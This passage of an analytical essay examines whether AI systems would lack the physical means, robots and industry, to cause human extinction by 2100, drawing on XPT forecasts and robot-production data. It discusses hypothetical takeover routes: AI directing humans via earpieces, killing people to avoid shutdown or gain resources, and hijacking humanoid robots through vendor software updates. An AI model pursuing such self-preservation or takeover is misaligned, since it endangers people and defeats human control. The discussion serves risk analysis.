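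Cotra also mentions a route that might not need humanoid robots. An AI could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The people would be building machines to replace them, possibly without knowing it. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks a new kind of technology might take decades to develop.

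Alternatively, an AI could keep some workers alive. Cotra imagines people doing unskilled work while wearing head cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them, and asks whether a thousand might be enough if robots did nearly everything else. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1% of each job, the part machines can't do, is spread all over the world. If an AI needs material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do that part.

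A world with only a thousand human workers would count as extinction in the XPT, but a world with 20 million would not. Cotra's smaller workforce assumes millions of machines, so an AI could rely on few enough people to fall below the XPT's threshold only if most of the robots already existed.

Self-sufficiency matters less to an AI that does not need to survive. Someone might build one as a weapon, or it might pursue a goal that it could complete before its power ran out. An AI might also wrongly believe that it could manage without people. In each case it could kill its own maintainers, so the self-sufficiency that Cotra requires is not strictly necessary. But such an AI would have little time to hunt for survivors, and would need something that kept killing after it stopped running, such as a virus or a change to the atmosphere.

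This reply also fits poorly with the usual reasons for expecting an AI to kill people. Some XPT teams thought an AI might do so to prevent a shutdown or to get more resources. An AI that kills people to avoid being switched off gains nothing if the power then fails, and one that wants resources for a long project has to keep running to use them. Not caring about survival is therefore more plausible for an AI that people use as a weapon than for one that is trying to take over.

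A takeover does not raise the same problem, because the workers stay alive and the AI would mostly need them to keep doing their ordinary jobs. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Human intermediaries are a much better answer to the physical-means objection for takeover than for extinction, because an AI would need something else to do people's jobs before it could kill everyone and keep operating.

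## Will capable robots arrive in time, and would they change the forecasts?

Premise 3 is that AI systems will not have capable robots, and the industry to support them, by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics relied partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people can be hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but could not see and move around as well as a one-year-old. A common explanation is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how complicated they are. The skeptics inferred that AI would gain advanced physical abilities later than cognitive ones.

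They also expected a "long tail" of tasks that still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Once capable machines exist, people still have to buy, install and learn to trust them. Blake thought forecasters often underestimate people's attachment to old technology. Ash doubted extinction scenarios without "crazy advancement in robotics," and added that this might come from knowing too well how hard machines are to keep running. Quentin, one of the concerned participants, called the delay in integrating AI into the economy the most interesting and helpful point on the skeptics' side.

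These are all reasons to expect a delay, but 2100 is decades away. Moravec's paradox is about which abilities come first, and is little help in predicting how much later the others will follow. A self-driving car from Stanford won a desert race in 2005, and 15 years later, in 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. If capable robots took three times as long, starting now, they would arrive in 2071. Driving is only one job, though, and learning to handle the rare situations that arise across all jobs could take much longer.

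### What robots do today

Most humanoid robots can't yet do much useful work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that most demand was for research or marketing.

Sales have grown quickly since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, and that most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

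Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the same half-year. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone. The compilers presumably disagree about which machines are humanoids.

Counterpoint and TechNode also disagree about what the robots are used for. By Counterpoint's count, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots in six months. In TechNode's figures, more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" may well include robots that companies rent out for shows.

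None of these counts measures how often a robot succeeds at an unfamiliar task or how many hours it works without help. They also don't separate robots that act on their own from robots that a person steers remotely. The difference matters for robots that produce training data, because people commonly guide them through a task so that a model can learn from the recording.

Public demonstrations are also a poor guide to routine work. Beijing held another half marathon for humanoids in April 2026, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) describes significant advances on the previous year's race. Running 21 kilometers tests balance and batteries, but not the skills needed to maintain a power plant, such as loosening rusted bolts. Factory deployments are better evidence. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, has groups of robots on production lines for electronics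 and car parts, and that a competitor, Galbot, has tested its robots on the battery maker CATL's lines. But Counterpoint describes practical solutions as only "emerging," and for standardized tasks such as moving, sorting and inspecting goods.

Some prominent roboticists expect progress with hands to be slow. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from videos of people at work, because video leaves out the sense of touch. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Science Robotics* the same year that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that robots have no comparable store of data. Two skeptics in the follow-up study had similarly said in 2023 that they would change their views on AI progress if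 AI could learn from sensory data as people do. But Goldberg also proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough that customers buy them, then collecting data while the robots work. The companies now buying robots to produce training data are trying to close the same gap more directly.

### From one million robots to a billion

If there were a million capable robots today, ten doublings would bring the number to about a billion. That would happen by 2100, 74 years from now, if each doubling took 7.4 years or less. If the first million did not exist until 2050, each doubling would have to take five years or less.

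The table compares this with how fast output of existing robots has been growing, using Denain and Rivière's estimates.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 28 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 35 years |
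| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 82 years |

Only robotic arms, a mature product, have been growing too slowly to double ten times by 2100. The humanoid trend is the least reliable, since doubling is easy when the numbers are tiny and most customers don't need the robots to be useful. But humanoids could grow at less than a tenth of their present pace and still double ten times by then.

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027 because they had become able to do most manual work. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, or fewer if the robots have dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière think factories could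 clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

At 10 million a year, making a billion robots would still take a century, so output would have to keep growing, though not beyond what other industries have reached. Denain and Rivière calculate that a humanoid factory could make about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars. The world makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year, so a robot industry of that size would reach a billion robots in about a dozen years, ignoring those that wear out.

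Their forecast assumes that ordinary people run the factories, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considered a faster route in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). AI systems would design the machines and manage the factories, and robots would gradually take over the physical work, including making more robots. Growth could speed up because manufacturers get better with practice. Forethought estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took two years, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, ten doublings would take less than 11 years.

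Later work tries to calculate from economic data how fast a fully automated economy could expand. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the US government's accounts of what each industry buys from every other, and estimates that physical output would double about once a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a podcast episode about a series on the same subject, gives the same result by the same method, so the two should not count as independent estimates.

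Materials and energy would limit this growth, but probably not enough to make premise 3 true. The podcast's guest argues that scarce raw materials are no hard barrier, which seems right at least for metal. A billion 60-kilogram humanoids would weigh about 3% as much as the steel the world makes in a year. Precision parts are a tighter limit. If each robot needs six planetary reducers, a billion humanoids would require 2,000 years of production at today's rate, so the parts industry would also have to grow enormously.

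A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar power limits how fast automated factories can double. A solar panel takes about one to two years to generate the energy used to make it. Even if all the panels' output went into making more panels, the supply would take roughly 0.7 to 1.4 years to double. That is a problem for forecasts of monthly robot doubling, but it is well within 7.4 years.

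These growth estimates don't fully answer the skeptics, because they assume free labor, which means robots that can already do all the physical work. AI Frontiers argues that AI able to do cognitive work could also do physical work, because building the machinery is "relatively straightforward," but Brooks doubts this. If the skeptics are right about premise 3, it is probably because capable robots take many decades to invent, since factories could produce them in large numbers fairly quickly once they are invented.

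Even a billion robots would not by themselves give an AI control of anything. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots that factories made in 2025 were vacuum cleaners. Robots also need charging, repairs and spare parts, and their owners can switch them off. To use them, an AI would have to be running them already or hack into them. Gaining control might be easier if a few companies dominate the market. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count for early 2026, so an AI that could send software updates to both companies' robots might reach most new humanoids.

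### Did robots matter to the forecasters?

Participants in the follow-up study forecast whether, by 2030, an AI system with suitable robot hardware would assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. One successful demonstration would be enough. The median skeptic thought this 5% likely and the median concerned participant 20%. The skeptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.20% if the robot succeeded and 0.12% if it did not. The concerned group's medians were 25% and 20%.

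More than half of the study's 11 skeptics would not change their estimates if the robot succeeded, but the exact number is unclear because some labels in the appendix table seem to be misplaced. As labeled, the table shows that nine skeptics would not change their estimates and that four of the five concerned participants who answered would raise theirs. The same table shows all seven concerned participants who answered becoming less worried after a war between major powers, while in the study's main results such a war raises the group's median to 40%. The main text also describes the concerned participants as unanimous about the robot. That matches the figures labeled as a question about AI coding, where all five concerned participants and five of the 11 skeptics would raise their estimates.

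Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Flint, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Flint gave the robot a 75% chance of succeeding, far higher than most skeptics did, and put the risk at 1.10% whether or not it succeeded. Yael gave it a 33% chance and put the risk at 21% if it succeeded and 15.78% if it did not, for an overall forecast of 17.5%. Their forecasts were therefore 16.4 percentage points apart. The gap would widen to 19.9 points if the robot succeeded and narrow to 14.7 if it failed.

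Flint's answer is consistent with the skeptic's view that dangerous AI would first need a major physical presence in people's lives, because a robot that builds one model car hardly amounts to that. The demonstration could take place in a laboratory, after many failed attempts, on a machine that costs millions and needs constant attention. Someone who thinks robots matter a great deal could still ignore it, so the question is a weak test of whether doubts about physical power led to the low forecasts.

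Two other questions came closer. One was whether a panel of top superforecasters in 2030 would be more than 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The skeptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe was 0.75% if the panel was that sure and 0.19% if it wasn't, a much larger difference than the robot made. The skeptics evidently thought it mattered whether the means to kill everyone would exist, but those means might be a virus, which doesn't require robots.

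The other question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which would be hard to achieve without much automated physical work. The median skeptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 43%. The skeptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe was 0.50% if such growth happened and 0.10% if it did not. Even with rapid growth, their forecast would still be far below the concerned group's 20%.

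The survey after the XPT supports the same conclusion. Hadshar reports that assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Removing doubts about timing therefore narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the superforecasters' doubt must have been about what such AI would do, or about how much it could do by 2100.

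There is some evidence that capable robots would change the forecasts. When the survey moved the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3%, while the experts' rose only to 7%. People who expect AI to need many decades to build up its physical power would answer this way, but so would people who expect AI to stay under control at first and become dangerous later.

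### The forecasts so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts on 38 of the XPT's shorter-term questions with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On three tests of language models, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the experts 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and the superforecasters' median date for a gold medal had been 2035.

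These errors are all about software. They are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI becomes more intelligent, but a skeptic can accept that the superforecasters made them and still hold the physical-means objection. Moravec's paradox predicts roughly this pattern, with machines winning medals in mathematics before they can tidy a kitchen.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake with physical technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. These results give some support to Ash's view that deployment takes longer than people think. But hydrogen and carbon capture depend heavily on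 subsidies, whereas a robot that could do a worker's job for less than the worker's wages would have plenty of buyers.

Robots also depend on software more than hydrogen plants do. Factories can already build arms, legs and motors, but it is harder to get robots to do useful things in unfamiliar places. If the methods that improved language models also work for controlling robots, the superforecasters may have underestimated progress in robotics for the same reason they underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. But their mistakes about software matter much less if the main obstacles are the sense of touch and a shortage of data.

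The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so the results don't favor either side's estimate of extinction risk. More questions will resolve in 2030. Among the AI questions the institute highlights, the closest to robotics is about labor force participation in rich countries, which could fall for many reasons other than robots.
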